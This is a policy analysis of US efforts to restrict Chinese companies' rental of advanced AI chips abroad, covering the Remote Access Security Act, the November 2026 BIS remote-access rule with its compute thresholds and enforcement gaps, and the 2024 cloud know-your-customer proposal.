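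Neither version would itself ban rentals. BIS would still have to write regulations setting out which chips and customers need a licence and how it will judge applications. Under the House text, the Commerce Department would have to keep two congressional committees informed about the risk any such regulations address, how they address it and how they might affect the US economy. It would not need the committees' approval.

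### The dispute over what counts as cloud infrastructure

IAPS supports the bill but argues that the Senate version covers too few services. It relies on definitions from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, which sorts cloud services by how much the customer controls. With IaaS, the customer rents raw capacity and chooses the operating system and everything that runs on it. With platform as a service (PaaS), the cloud company manages the system, and the customer runs their own programs on it using tools the company supports. With software as a service (SaaS), the customer uses a finished program, such as online email or a chatbot.

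The Senate bill would cover a Chinese company that rented 10,000 bare GPUs and installed its own training software, because that is IaaS. It would not cover the company if it uploaded the same code and data to a managed training service running on the same GPUs, which is PaaS, even though the resulting model could be identical. IAPS recommends adding PaaS to the definition, including any managed service that lets customers "develop, train, fine-tune, or operate an artificial intelligence model".

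The criticism is sound, though the narrow definition would probably still cover the largest known deals. Companies training leading models usually want close control over their clusters, and agreements such as Tencent's in Japan look much more like renting raw capacity than buying a managed service. But a cloud company can change a service's category by adding a layer of its own software, and the companies with the largest Chinese contracts would have an obvious reason to do so if only one category required a licence.

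Adding SaaS would be a bigger step because it would reach AI models themselves. IAPS thinks the House text already appears to do this. BIS could then require a licence before people abroad could use an American chatbot, even if they never received a copy of the model. A letter from the commerce secretary to the AI company Anthropic showed that BIS's power to do this under current law is uncertain. The secretary used powers over military intelligence to require a licence to export the company's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals anywhere. The letter defined an export as sending or taking a model out of the United States. IAPS considers it unclear whether that includes using the model through a website, but Anthropic shut off access anyway.

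A law covering SaaS would remove that doubt, but it would also give the executive branch power over a lot of ordinary software. IAPS proposes limiting the bill to items on the Commerce Control List, which would only partly solve this problem because the list includes many commercial encryption products as well as advanced chips. IAPS also considered limiting the bill to a list of the relevant chip classifications. That would be much narrower, but Congress would have to amend the list whenever BIS wanted to cover something new.

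### From the House floor to the defence bill

The House first passed a version of RASA in September 2024, as H.R. 8152, but the Senate did not act on it. Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, reintroduced it in April 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 51 to 0. The full House debated it on 12 January 2026. Representative Bill Huizenga, speaking in favor, argued that "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either." No member spoke against the bill, and it passed 369 to 22.

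Republican Senators Dave McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democratic Senators Ron Wyden and Chris Coons introduced the Senate version in December 2025. It went to the Senate Banking Committee and was still there in March, according to Latham & Watkins. Freshfields suggested in July that RASA might become law as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes.

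The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill for fiscal 2027 on 8 December. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report, the text includes three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment: the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act. RASA is not among them.

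Some of RASA's substance may still be in the defence bill under another name. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the AI Overwatch Act includes language backed by McCormick on Chinese companies' remote use of chips in overseas data centres. The act's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, said that export-control legislation by McCormick and others was "baked into" the defence bill (IANS, *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now*, 2026). Neither article shows whether the language gives BIS authority over rentals, which is RASA's main purpose.

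Banks's July summary describes a narrower measure. Before approving licences to export less advanced AI chips to countries of concern, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that the exports would not "facilitate remote access by unauthorized parties", according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). This condition would apply to chip exports and would not let BIS require a licence from a cloud company that already has the chips.

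On 9 December, the defence bill was due before the House Rules Committee and still needed final votes in both chambers, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) ("Proposed US defence bill contains three laws on chip exports to China"). If RASA does not pass, either separately or as part of another bill, before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

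### Should renting be restricted at all?

Supporters of restrictions argue that renting chips gives a Chinese company the same training capability as buying them. This is largely true. An H100 does the same calculations for a tenant as for an owner, and the tenant keeps the trained model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up about a terabyte, which a company can download in a few hours over a fast connection. The company would still have the model if the cloud provider later cut off its account.

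Owning chips still has advantages over renting them. An owner can keep using them after relations with the supplier break down, resell them, or put them in a secure facility. Chinese military agencies would probably be reluctant to run secret work on computers that an American company operates. These are good reasons to treat a rented chip as somewhat less dangerous than a sold one, but they do little to reduce the concern that Chinese companies could train leading commercial models that the military could use later.

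Renting could substantially increase China's access to advanced compute. IAPS estimates an increase of about 60%, based on King's figure of 670,000 H100-equivalents of rented compute. The percentage depends heavily on how much compute China has from other sources. ChinaTalk's estimates of domestic, imported and smuggled chips add up to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents. Relative to that total, King's figure would be an increase of about 37%, and ChinaTalk's own higher estimate of rented compute would be an increase of about 57%.

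The main argument against restrictions is that renting keeps the chips within American reach. A cloud company can see which accounts use its machines and can disconnect a customer or refuse to renew a contract, none of which is possible once a chip has been shipped to Shenzhen. But this advantage depends on who runs the data centre and whether anyone monitors it. The big American cloud providers have not disclosed how much they rent to Chinese companies, and Nvidia's visits to Megaspeed did not account for all of its chips. The US government also needs legal power to order a disconnection if the cloud company would rather keep the customer. The argument is therefore stronger against a complete ban than against RASA, which would allow BIS to license some rentals and stop others.

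Renting also earns money for American companies and their partners. Tencent's $1.2 billion deal works out at $80,000 per B200, more than twice the roughly $34,000 per GPU that Megaspeed's import records imply. The loss from a restriction would depend on how many other customers want the chips. When AI chips are scarce, a cloud company that loses a Chinese tenant can find another fairly easily, and Nvidia sells the same number of chips. In a glut, some data centres would stand empty and Nvidia would lose orders. The loss would also be uneven, since a cloud company in Johor that had built its business around one Chinese customer could fail even while global demand was strong.

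The last argument is that restricting rentals would help Chinese chipmakers. According to Techkoll, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators in December that earlier generations of American technology should be available to China so that the country stays dependent on US infrastructure. He was talking about technology in general, but the argument applies to rentals too. Engineers who train models on rented Nvidia chips write software for those chips, and moving it to a Chinese processor takes time. If they lose the rented chips, they have more reason to switch, and Chinese manufacturers gain customers whose money can pay for better designs.

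This is probably partly right over several years, but less so over the next one or two. Chinese chipmakers can replace the lost compute only if they can make enough advanced chips, and US limits on manufacturing equipment are meant to prevent that. A large domestic industry has also developed despite renting, and by ChinaTalk's count Chinese-made chips already supply about 900,000 H100-equivalents. Companies that serve users inside China, where data rules favour local data centres, have reasons to buy these chips whatever happens to rentals abroad.

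A restriction could also push some customers towards smuggling. A company that can legally rent Blackwell chips in Malaysia has little reason to buy them from a dealer in Shenzhen at a premium. If it could no longer rent them, smuggled chips would become more attractive, and these are much harder for the US government to monitor than rented ones. The size of this effect is unknown, but tighter rules on rentals would work better alongside stronger enforcement against smuggling.

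There is a good case for giving BIS authority over large rentals to Chinese companies, because without it the government cannot use the control that renting is supposed to preserve. The case for prohibiting all such rentals is weaker, because it depends on how quickly Chinese chipmakers could fill the gap, and the evidence on that is limited.

### What a statute would add to the November 2026 rule

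BIS restricted many rentals without waiting for Congress. Its November 2026 rule regulates the movement of the chip, which ECRA clearly covers, and treats planned large-scale rental to Chinese companies as an end use that needs a licence. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* notes that the rule narrows the position in the advisory opinions but does not completely overturn it.

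The approach cannot easily reach data centres in the United States. If Nvidia sells chips to a cloud company in Virginia, nothing leaves the country, so BIS has no export to license, and the cloud company can rent the chips to ByteDance. Cotton wrote to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in December asking him to close this gap, according to CBS News' *Cotton presses Bessent to close U.S. data center loophole for Chinese firms* (2026). The Treasury and the National Security Council had directed BIS to issue the November rule. Until someone closes the gap, tighter rules abroad may send some Chinese customers to American data centres. RASA could cover these customers because its definition depends on where the user is relative to the chip, not on whether the chip has crossed a border.

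A statute would also help with chips that are already abroad. A cloud company in Malaysia that bought 50,000 GPUs in 2025 might need no new hardware to serve a Chinese customer in 2027. BIS could argue that taking on the customer changes the chips' end use and is therefore an in-country transfer, much as it did in its May 2025 guidance. But the company could reply that it bought the chips to rent out and is still renting them out. RASA would let BIS require a licence for the rental itself, whether or not the chips' end use had changed.

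The bill would put BIS's authority on firmer ground more generally. McCormick said that under current law BIS "has no authority to require a license" when someone trains a model by remote access. The November rule shows that he overstated this, at least for data centres that need new chips. But if BIS later tried to regulate cloud services directly without a new statute, a company could quote McCormick and other sponsors against it in court. Judges do not have to accept legislators' opinions about what an earlier Congress enacted, but years of bills meant to give BIS that power would not help the government's case.

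### How far courts can review BIS

Companies that object to a federal regulation usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a court set aside a rule that is arbitrary, badly explained or beyond the agency's powers. ECRA exempts BIS from most of that law, including the part on judicial review, so a cloud company cannot normally ask a judge to decide whether BIS had good evidence for a chip rule or considered its costs properly.

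It can still bring a constitutional claim, or argue that BIS acted outside the powers Congress gave it (*ultra vires*). Courts set a very high bar for *ultra vires* claims. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a textile company in Xinjiang argued that ECRA did not allow the Commerce Department to put it on the Entity List over alleged forced labour. The federal appeals court in Washington refused to order its removal while the case continued, because the company had not shown that the department violated a clear and mandatory limit in the statute.

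By that standard, a company would struggle to overturn the November rule, which concerns physical chips. It would have a better argument against a rule that required licences for cloud services alone, because ECRA does not mention a power to require them. But ECRA does not explicitly forbid such a rule either, so BIS might win the case without RASA.

Criminal prosecutions are a more serious test of the agency's authority. Prosecutors would have to convince a judge that renting out a chip was unlawful under the statute and the regulations, and a jury that the defendant had broken the law wilfully. Courts usually resolve real doubt about the scope of a criminal law in the defendant's favour, so a clear statutory reference to remote access would help prosecutors.

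The House version of RASA amends ten sections of ECRA but leaves the exemption from judicial review unchanged. Regulations on remote access would therefore have the same protection from lawsuits as regulations on shipments. This protection matters more under the House text than the Senate one, because the House text would let BIS regulate a far wider range of customers and services.

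## The November 2026 US rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies

BIS published its remote access rule on 19 November 2026, and it took effect the same day. The rule adds § 744.24 to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre abroad now needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide a large amount of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another Country Group D:5 country. The licence requirement applies to the movement of the chips, not to the rental of compute.

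The rule also introduces a licence requirement for five countries, repeals the AI Diffusion Rule and tightens checks on factories that make advanced chips for certain foreign designers.

Section 744.24 extends US controls on advanced chips from those a Chinese company owns to those it uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes the section as "a logical extension of existing controls". Since November 2023, Chinese-headquartered companies have needed a licence to obtain advanced chips, even through subsidiaries abroad. BIS confirmed in guidance on 31 May 2026 that this was still the law, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's client alert *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026).

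### Drafted outside BIS

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally writes its own rules. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), stated that the Treasury Department had written and ordered this one together with the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

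The rule also came out quickly. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported that BIS released the 132-page text on a Monday without having published a draft for comment. It was law by Thursday. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Macau Daily Times, 2026) reported that Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before the release, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive. The executive was Alice Huang, formerly of Megaspeed. Nvidia had reinstated Jensen Huang by 23 November.

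Who drafted the rule probably matters little in court, because BIS issued it under the Commerce Department's own powers and the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) shields it from most lawsuits. Authorship may matter more in daily practice, because the BIS staff who answer companies' questions and decide on licence applications will be interpreting a text that other departments wrote.

### What triggers the licence

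Suppose a cloud company in Osaka orders 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips from a server maker in Taiwan, and has agreed to rent 500 of them to Alibaba. BIS controls the shipment of these chips from Taiwan to Japan. The server maker has seen the Alibaba contract, so it has knowledge of the planned use. The 500 chips have a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 18 million, above the rule's limit of 12 million. The server maker therefore needs a licence. If Alibaba were renting only 300 chips, the total would be 10.8 million and § 744.24 would not require a licence.

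The wording appears to require a licence for all 1,000 chips, not just Alibaba's 500. The control applies to chips destined for a data centre that will provide significant compute to Chinese companies, whichever tenant will use them. A cloud company with one large Chinese customer could therefore need licences to expand the same site for a Japanese bank. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

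The BIS rule covers "direct or indirect" access, so it applies to a Chinese company that rents through a reseller if the supplier knows about it. The rule also covers compute provided "to or for" a Chinese company. This appears to include managed services in which the cloud company runs the training itself, which the Senate version of the Remote Access Security Act would not cover.

The limit applies wherever the data centre is and whatever the Chinese company does. Volvo Cars is based in Sweden, but the Chinese car group Geely is its majority owner. If a German data centre rented 500 B200 chips to Volvo for developing driver-assistance software, the data centre's chip supplier could need a licence, even though nobody involved was in China or working for its military.

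The rule covers the chips in ECCN 3A090 and the servers in 4A090, along with related software and technology. It does not cover memory chips sold separately, which are in 3A090.c. BIS added products that it lists elsewhere, such as encryption equipment, if they also meet the definitions for advanced chips or servers.

Suppliers can't avoid the control by building the chips into a larger product. Under the EAR's usual *de minimis* rule, a foreign-made product with American parts falls outside US control if those parts make up only a small share of its value, generally up to 25%. Morrison Foerster reads § 744.24 as removing that exemption when anyone in the supply chain knows of a prohibited use. The change probably matters little for ordinary AI servers, where the chips account for most of the price, but it covers larger systems in which the American share would otherwise fall below the threshold.

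BIS will review licence applications case by case, which is more lenient than its policy on sales. BIS presumes denial if a Chinese company wants to buy a B200, but the company might still be able to rent one abroad under a licence.

### How much compute 12 million TPP is

The limit corresponds to a fairly small cluster:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 B200s

At eight chips per server, that is 95 H100 servers or 42 B200 servers. Either set would draw less than a megawatt before cooling, while a large AI data centre can draw hundreds of megawatts.

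Dividing the TPP by 16 gives the cluster's speed in the 16-bit arithmetic that developers have commonly used for training. The result is 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷. Real training runs reach only part of the theoretical speed, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. At 40% utilisation over 90 days, which is about 7.8 million seconds, the cluster would perform:

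7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens, or word fragments, and that each token used 37 billion of the model's parameters. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the run needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A cluster at the limit could do that in a little over four months. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, also from 2024, needed 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which would take the same cluster four years. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which California's 2025 law on frontier AI starts to apply, would take more than ten years.

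BIS says it aims to keep Chinese companies from using enough compute to train or run "advanced SI models". (SI stands for "super intelligence", which a recent executive order told agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence".) For training, the limit achieves this by a wide margin. A company just below it could train a model that was good by 2024 standards, but could not train a leading one from scratch. It could do more by adapting an existing model, which takes much less compute, or by running one for its customers.

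Because TPP measures speed, the limit depends on how many chips a customer can use, not how long it uses them. A company could rent 750 H100s for a year without triggering § 744.24, but renting 1,000 H100s for 90 days would exceed the limit, even though the year-long rental provides about three times as much computing.

### One customer or all of them

The limit could apply to each Chinese customer separately or to all of a data centre's Chinese customers together. If a data centre rents 200 B200s each to Alibaba, Baidu and a Chinese car maker, each customer has 7.2 million TPP, but the total is 21.6 million.

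BIS uses both descriptions in the rule's introduction. The summary refers to data centres that supply significant volumes of compute to "companies" headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau, while the background discussion refers to computing power provided to "an entity" headquartered there. The law firms that analysed the rule are also split between the two terms. Morrison Foerster refers to compute for "companies", while Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* refers to compute for "an entity".

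These phrases don't show whether the limit applies to each customer or to all of them combined, since lawyers often use a singular noun to cover several companies and a plural noun to cover any one of them. There are reasonable arguments for both readings. If the limit applied to each customer, a Chinese group could try to stay under it by renting through several subsidiaries. But a combined limit would restrict many small customers who could not train a large model together, which goes beyond the rule's stated purpose. Under a combined limit, a data centre's tenth Chinese customer could also create a licence requirement by renting a single server.

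A cautious cloud company will add up the compute used by all its Chinese customers, because doing so satisfies both readings of the rule. Morrison Foerster regards the threshold and the method of adding up compute as key subjects for public comments, which BIS will accept until 19 January 2027. BIS could clarify which reading is correct in its response.

### Linked sites and later changes of use

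Compute at several sites counts together if they are "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites whose connections let them pool capacity, spread work and copy data so that they operate as one. A purely digital connection is enough. Suppose a cloud company gives a Chinese customer 500 H100s in Tokyo and another 500 in Osaka. Each site provides 7.9 million TPP. If the customer's jobs can move between them as though they were one data centre, the total is 15.8 million TPP and the company's chip suppliers need licences. If the sites run separately, neither reaches the limit.

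If a data centre takes on a Chinese customer after the chips have arrived, BIS treats the change as an in-country transfer. Whoever makes the transfer, such as the data centre's owner or operator, must get a licence before the service exceeds the limit, even if they had no part in the original purchase. For example, a company that took over a bankrupt Japanese data centre and rented its 5,000 H100s to ByteDance would need a licence, although it had never dealt with Nvidia.

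Under § 744.24, renting to a Japanese bank and renting to ByteDance are therefore different end uses. A company could still argue that ECRA doesn't allow BIS to treat a change of tenant as a "transfer" when the machines don't move or change owners, though courts set a high bar for such claims.

Data centres that were already above the limit when the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Applying by then is not enough. The EAR give BIS up to 90 days to decide an application or pass it to the President, and some delays do not count towards that period, so a company that applied on the first day could still miss the deadline. Suppliers whose shipments were already on the way had a separate 30-day grace period, subject to conditions.

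### The exemption for recommendation systems

Section 744.24 does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what each user sees. BIS says it exempted these systems because they "do not pose the same national security threat" as advanced AI models. The exemption is valuable to companies such as ByteDance, whose TikTok app depends on recommendations, and Alibaba, which runs some of the world's largest online shops.

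It is also hard to police, because a recommendation system runs on the same chips as a language model. A company could rent 2,000 H100s for recommendations and 500 for a chatbot. If the recommendation chips don't count, it is under the limit. If it then uses 300 of them to train the chatbot, it is over the limit, but no hardware has moved and the cloud company may not notice. A company would be most tempted to do this at night, when fewer people are shopping or watching videos and many of the chips would otherwise sit idle.

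Monitoring would help somewhat. Training a large language model keeps hundreds of chips working at a steady, high load for weeks, whereas demand for recommendations rises and falls with the number of users. But companies also train their recommendation systems, and the newest of these are designed much like language models, so their power use and network traffic may look similar. A cloud company would have to inspect the customer's software to be certain which kind of model it was training, and many customers would refuse for good commercial reasons.

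### Three reported rentals

The best-known rental deals are all far above the limit, or almost certainly so. Tencent's agreement in Japan covers 15,000 B200s, or about 540 million TPP, 45 times the limit. Japan is not one of the five countries where advanced chips now generally need a licence, so before November the provider's suppliers could send it more chips without a licence. Section 744.24 now requires a licence for new chips at that site, and the provider needs its own licence by February to keep serving Tencent with the chips it already has.

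In Indonesia, the customer is INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat had bought 32 racks of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for INF Tech to use in Jakarta. Indosat bought them for about $100 million from Aivres, the Californian company that also supplied Megaspeed. Each rack holds 72 chips, so there are about 2,300 in all. If each is about as fast as a B200, the total is about 83 million TPP, seven times the limit. INF Tech is far smaller than Tencent, so the rule covers more than China's technology giants. Indosat would also need a licence for more chips whoever the customer was, because Indonesia is one of the five countries.

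ByteDance's main overseas cluster is in the Malaysian state of Johor. Neither ByteDance nor Oracle, which operates the cluster, has said how many chips it uses, but 42 B200 servers would be enough to reach the limit, and the cluster was the largest Chinese rental project that ChinaTalk found. ByteDance could claim the exemption for any part of the cluster that runs TikTok's recommendations, but not for the language models that the Financial Times reported it was training in Southeast Asia.

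Because Oracle is an American company, it can still send chips to Malaysia for customers other than ByteDance without the new country licence, provided that the supplier files regular reports. That exemption does not cover the rule's other main licence requirement, § 744.24, so Oracle needs a licence to expand ByteDance's cluster.

These rentals were generally lawful before the rule, and BIS can still approve them. It could let Tencent keep the chips it rents in Japan but refuse any more, or set conditions on what Tencent trains. Companies will learn how BIS applies "case by case" review only from its first decisions, which it does not normally publish.

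### What a supplier can be shown to have known

Whether a company must get a licence depends on what it knows at the time of each transaction, and awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge. For example, Nvidia sells a chip to a server maker, which sells the server to a distributor, which delivers it to a cloud company, which may rent it to a reseller with customers in Beijing. The cloud company knows its direct customers, but Nvidia may know only that a data centre in Osaka has ordered a lot of hardware.

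This is harder because a cloud company may order chips months before it signs up the tenants who will use them. The supplier can ask for a written promise that no Chinese company will get more than the limit. If it believes the promise on good grounds, it lacks the knowledge that would require a licence under § 744.24. When a Chinese tenant later signs up, responsibility moves to the cloud company, which may be in a country where American investigators can't demand documents.

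Large deals should be easier to prove than small ones. Lenders often want to see a signed customer before they finance hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips, so loan documents are likely to name the tenant. A cluster of 15,000 chips also needs months of planning with the supplier over networking and cooling, which is hard to do without discussing its purpose. A rental of 400 chips to a new Singaporean company with an undisclosed Chinese parent leaves much less evidence.

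BIS expects data centres and exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including whether companies in D:5 countries own them directly or indirectly. These checks may miss an owner who has taken steps to hide.

BIS is also putting pressure on governments. It will monitor for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower status under US export controls. It may add foreign companies involved in evasion to the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them. These threats could persuade Malaysia or Japan to examine records that BIS could not get by itself, but a government with important trade ties to China may be reluctant to enforce an American rule against Chinese customers.

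### Splitting work between sites

A Chinese company could try to stay under the limit by renting 700 H100s from each of five unconnected cloud companies. The chips would provide 55 million TPP in total, but each cloud company would see only 11 million. The definition of linked data centres is easiest to apply when one company operates all the sites and connects them itself. If the customer connects them over the internet, a cloud company may not know that its customer is also renting from the other four.

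Some computing jobs are easier to split across sites than others. Answering users' questions is easy to divide, because each site can run its own copy of a model and the customer can send each question to whichever site is free. Generating practice data for a new model can be divided in much the same way. Ordinary training is much harder to split, because the chips constantly exchange results and slow links leave them idle. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers used a method called DiLoCo to show that separate groups of chips could train a language model while communicating about 500 times less often than usual. Their models were small, and developers still generally prefer a single site for large training runs.

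Splitting also becomes impractical at scale. To replace its 15,000 B200s with rentals below the limit, Tencent would need 46 sites, each with its own contract, and a dispute or technical fault at any of them could interrupt the work. A medium-sized company could realistically get a few thousand chips this way, but splitting is a poor substitute for the largest clusters.

### Chips already abroad

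Most of the compute that Chinese companies rent was in place before November 2026. The rule is weaker for these chips than for new ones, because a cloud company that keeps serving the same Chinese customer with the same machines is not exporting anything, and its unchanged service is hard to call a change of end use. This may be why the stated consequence of missing the 90-day deadline is that the company will "face future export restrictions", which would make it harder to get more chips.

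That is a serious threat to Oracle, which constantly buys new chips. A small provider in Johor that has filled its building and depends on one Chinese tenant has much less to lose. It could keep operating without a licence and collect rent for several years as its chips age. But it would still need spare parts and software updates, some of which are also subject to US controls, so its service would probably get worse over time. BIS could speed this up by adding the provider to the Entity List, as it did with Megaspeed.

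In the rule, BIS also makes claims about whether Chinese companies' earlier use of data centres abroad was legal. Morrison Foerster calls these claims "significant but contestable". They matter because cloud companies must tell BIS about their existing Chinese customers when they apply for a licence. If BIS regards some of those earlier arrangements as violations, the application could become evidence against the company.

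BIS might base such a claim on the headquarters test. In the rule, it says existing law requires a licence to export advanced chips "for" companies headquartered in China, as well as to them. Read broadly, this would cover chips that a Malaysian company bought solely to fill a ByteDance contract, even though the Malaysian company kept them. The argument is strongest where the customer chose the hardware, paid in advance and had the whole site to itself, because it then differed little from an owner.

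The arguments against this reading are stronger. The reading conflicts with the position that BIS had taken on cloud computing since 2009. BIS itself calls § 744.24 an extension of existing controls, and there would have been little to extend if those controls already covered rentals. Courts are also reluctant to punish people for breaking a law when the responsible agency had explained it differently. The reading would be more persuasive in a case against a company that had hidden its customer or served a forbidden military user, but older rules could already apply to that conduct.

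### Chinese penalties for obeying the rule

A cloud company that drops a Chinese customer to satisfy BIS may face lawsuits or government penalties in China. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 forbids organisations and individuals to carry out discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese companies, and those companies can sue for damages in Chinese courts. Under its own rules from the same year, the commerce ministry can prohibit compliance with particular foreign laws whose reach beyond their own borders it considers unjustified. The ministry can also put foreign companies that cut off Chinese customers on an "unreliable entity list" and bar them from trading with or investing in China.

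China has threatened to use these powers over chips before. In May 2025 it warned that anyone who helped carry out US guidance against using Huawei's Ascend AI chips might be violating the sanctions law. Chinese officials described the November rule in terms that would fit the same laws. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called it economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction" (蔺, 2026, *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'*, for the state news agency Xinhua).

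A cloud company's legal risk in China depends on what it has there. If a Singaporean provider with a Shanghai office and Chinese investors cancels Tencent's contract, Tencent can sue in China and, if it wins, seize the provider's assets there. A Japanese provider with no business in China could largely ignore such a judgment, but it can't ignore BIS, because it has no other source of comparable chips. Most providers will probably obey the American rule for that reason. They can reduce the risk in China by letting contracts expire instead of cancelling them, or by telling customers there is no capacity left.

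Chinese law may also make it harder to get a licence. BIS is likely to ask who ultimately owns the customer and what it will do with the chips. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. A cautious customer might withhold those details, or wait for approval that doesn't arrive before the February deadline.

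### Beijing's restraint so far

China's commerce ministry promised on 17 November to take countermeasures should the United States "insist on going its own way", according to *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), a report in the state-run Global Times. The ministry accused Washington of interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries. The complaint has some merit, because § 744.24 can restrict a deal between a Chinese customer and a Japanese provider that uses chips made in Taiwan.

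China's warning came "days before a Xi-Trump summit" (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*). The two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. According to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), the meeting was friendly but left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said the chip rule and an unfinished tariff deal were among the things that could test the improvement in relations.

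Within a week, Beijing had extended its pause on export restrictions for gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals needed to make chips and other electronics. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) reports that China is waiting to see how Washington enforces the new rules and keeping its options for retaliation open. Xi also wants stable relations with the United States before a Communist Party leadership congress in 2027.

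China's response may depend on the first licence decisions. BIS could approve most existing rentals and use the rule mainly to limit new ones, which would give Beijing little reason to act. If BIS refused Tencent or ByteDance a licence in February, Chinese officials would have to decide whether to carry out their threat, and the minerals would be an obvious place to start.

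## The 2024 proposal to make US cloud providers identify foreign customers

Whether a supplier needs a licence under § 744.24 depends on what it knows about the data centre's customers, and the cloud company is best placed to find out who they are. American cloud companies have no general legal duty to verify their customers' identities, but the Commerce Department proposed one in January 2024. Companies that sell infrastructure as a service (IaaS) would have had to check who their customers were, roughly as banks do when someone opens an account, a practice called know-your-customer (KYC).

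The department never issued a final rule, so the proposal is not binding. It is still the most complete official account of how the government might require American cloud companies to identify their users.

### Two orders and an emergency power

The proposal began as a measure against hackers. Foreign attackers were renting American servers, using them against American targets and moving to new servers before investigators could get the records. On 19 January 2021, the day before he left office, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the commerce secretary to propose identity checks on foreign customers of infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers. Trump (2021) invoked the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency over a threat from abroad. He relied on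 the emergency over cyberattacks that President Obama had declared in 2015.

In October 2023, President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to require American cloud providers to report when foreigners used their services to train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. It also called for foreign resellers of American cloud services to verify their customers' identities.

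Both orders led to a single proposed rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). BIS drafted it under a technology supply-chain programme that it had taken on in 2022, according to its announcement (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024). The rule would have been separate from the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

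Using emergency powers had a large advantage over export controls because they can apply even when no chip crosses a border. The proposal therefore covered data centres in Virginia, which § 744.24 cannot easily reach. However, the rule had to serve the purpose for which the emergency was declared. Checking customers to catch hackers clearly does, but checking them to stop Alibaba from training a commercial chatbot is harder to justify, and a president who wanted to do so would be wise to issue a new order.

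The proposal also left out much of the rental market described earlier. It covered any "US person" offering IaaS, including foreign branches of American companies, but BIS excluded their foreign subsidiaries after commenters argued that the 2021 order did not extend to them. If Oracle served ByteDance in Johor through a Malaysian subsidiary that owned the machines, the proposal would probably not have applied. It also would not have covered Megaspeed, a Singaporean company renting out its own chips.

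### Checking the customer

Each provider would have had to write and follow a customer identification programme. It would first establish whether a new customer and all of the customer's beneficial owners were US persons. If they were, the provider's duties ended there. If any of them was foreign, it had to collect:

- names and addresses, including the places from which the customer would use the service
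- for a company, the country under whose laws it was organised and the names of its beneficial owners
- the means and source of payment
- email addresses and telephone numbers
- the internet protocol (IP) addresses used to reach or manage the account, with the time of each access

BIS left out passport and other national identification numbers because commenters had convinced it that verifying them would be too burdensome.

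The provider then had to verify this information before opening the account, using documents, other methods such as database searches, or both. It needed a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. Its programme had to set out when it would refuse an unverified customer, restrict the account or close it. Customers had to report new beneficial owners. The provider had to recheck its information periodically and keep its records for two years after the account closed or was last used.

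The proposal defined a beneficial owner as an individual who owned or controlled at least 25% of the customer, or who exercised "substantial control" over it. BIS asked for comments on what substantial control should mean.

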